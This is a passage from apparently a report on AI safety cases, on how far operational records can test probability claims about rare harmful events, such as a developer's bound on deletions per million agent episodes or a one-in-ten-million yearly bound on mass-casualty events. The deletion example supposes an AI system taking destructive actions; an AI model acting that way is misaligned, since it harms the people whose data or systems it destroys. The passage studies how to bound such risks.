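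Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but concluded that the attempt can improve a safety case. Whether data can test a number depends on the event it describes. A developer who claims at most ten deletions per million episodes, and whose system runs 20 million episodes a month, would soon have enough data to find out whether the claim is wrong. Buhl and colleagues use a much stricter objective as an illustration, a yearly probability below one in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A system with a yearly probability of one in 1,000, 10,000 times the limit, would still have a 99% chance of running for ten years without such an event. A clean record therefore cannot show that a system meets this objective, and the number is only as credible as the argument about how such an event could happen.
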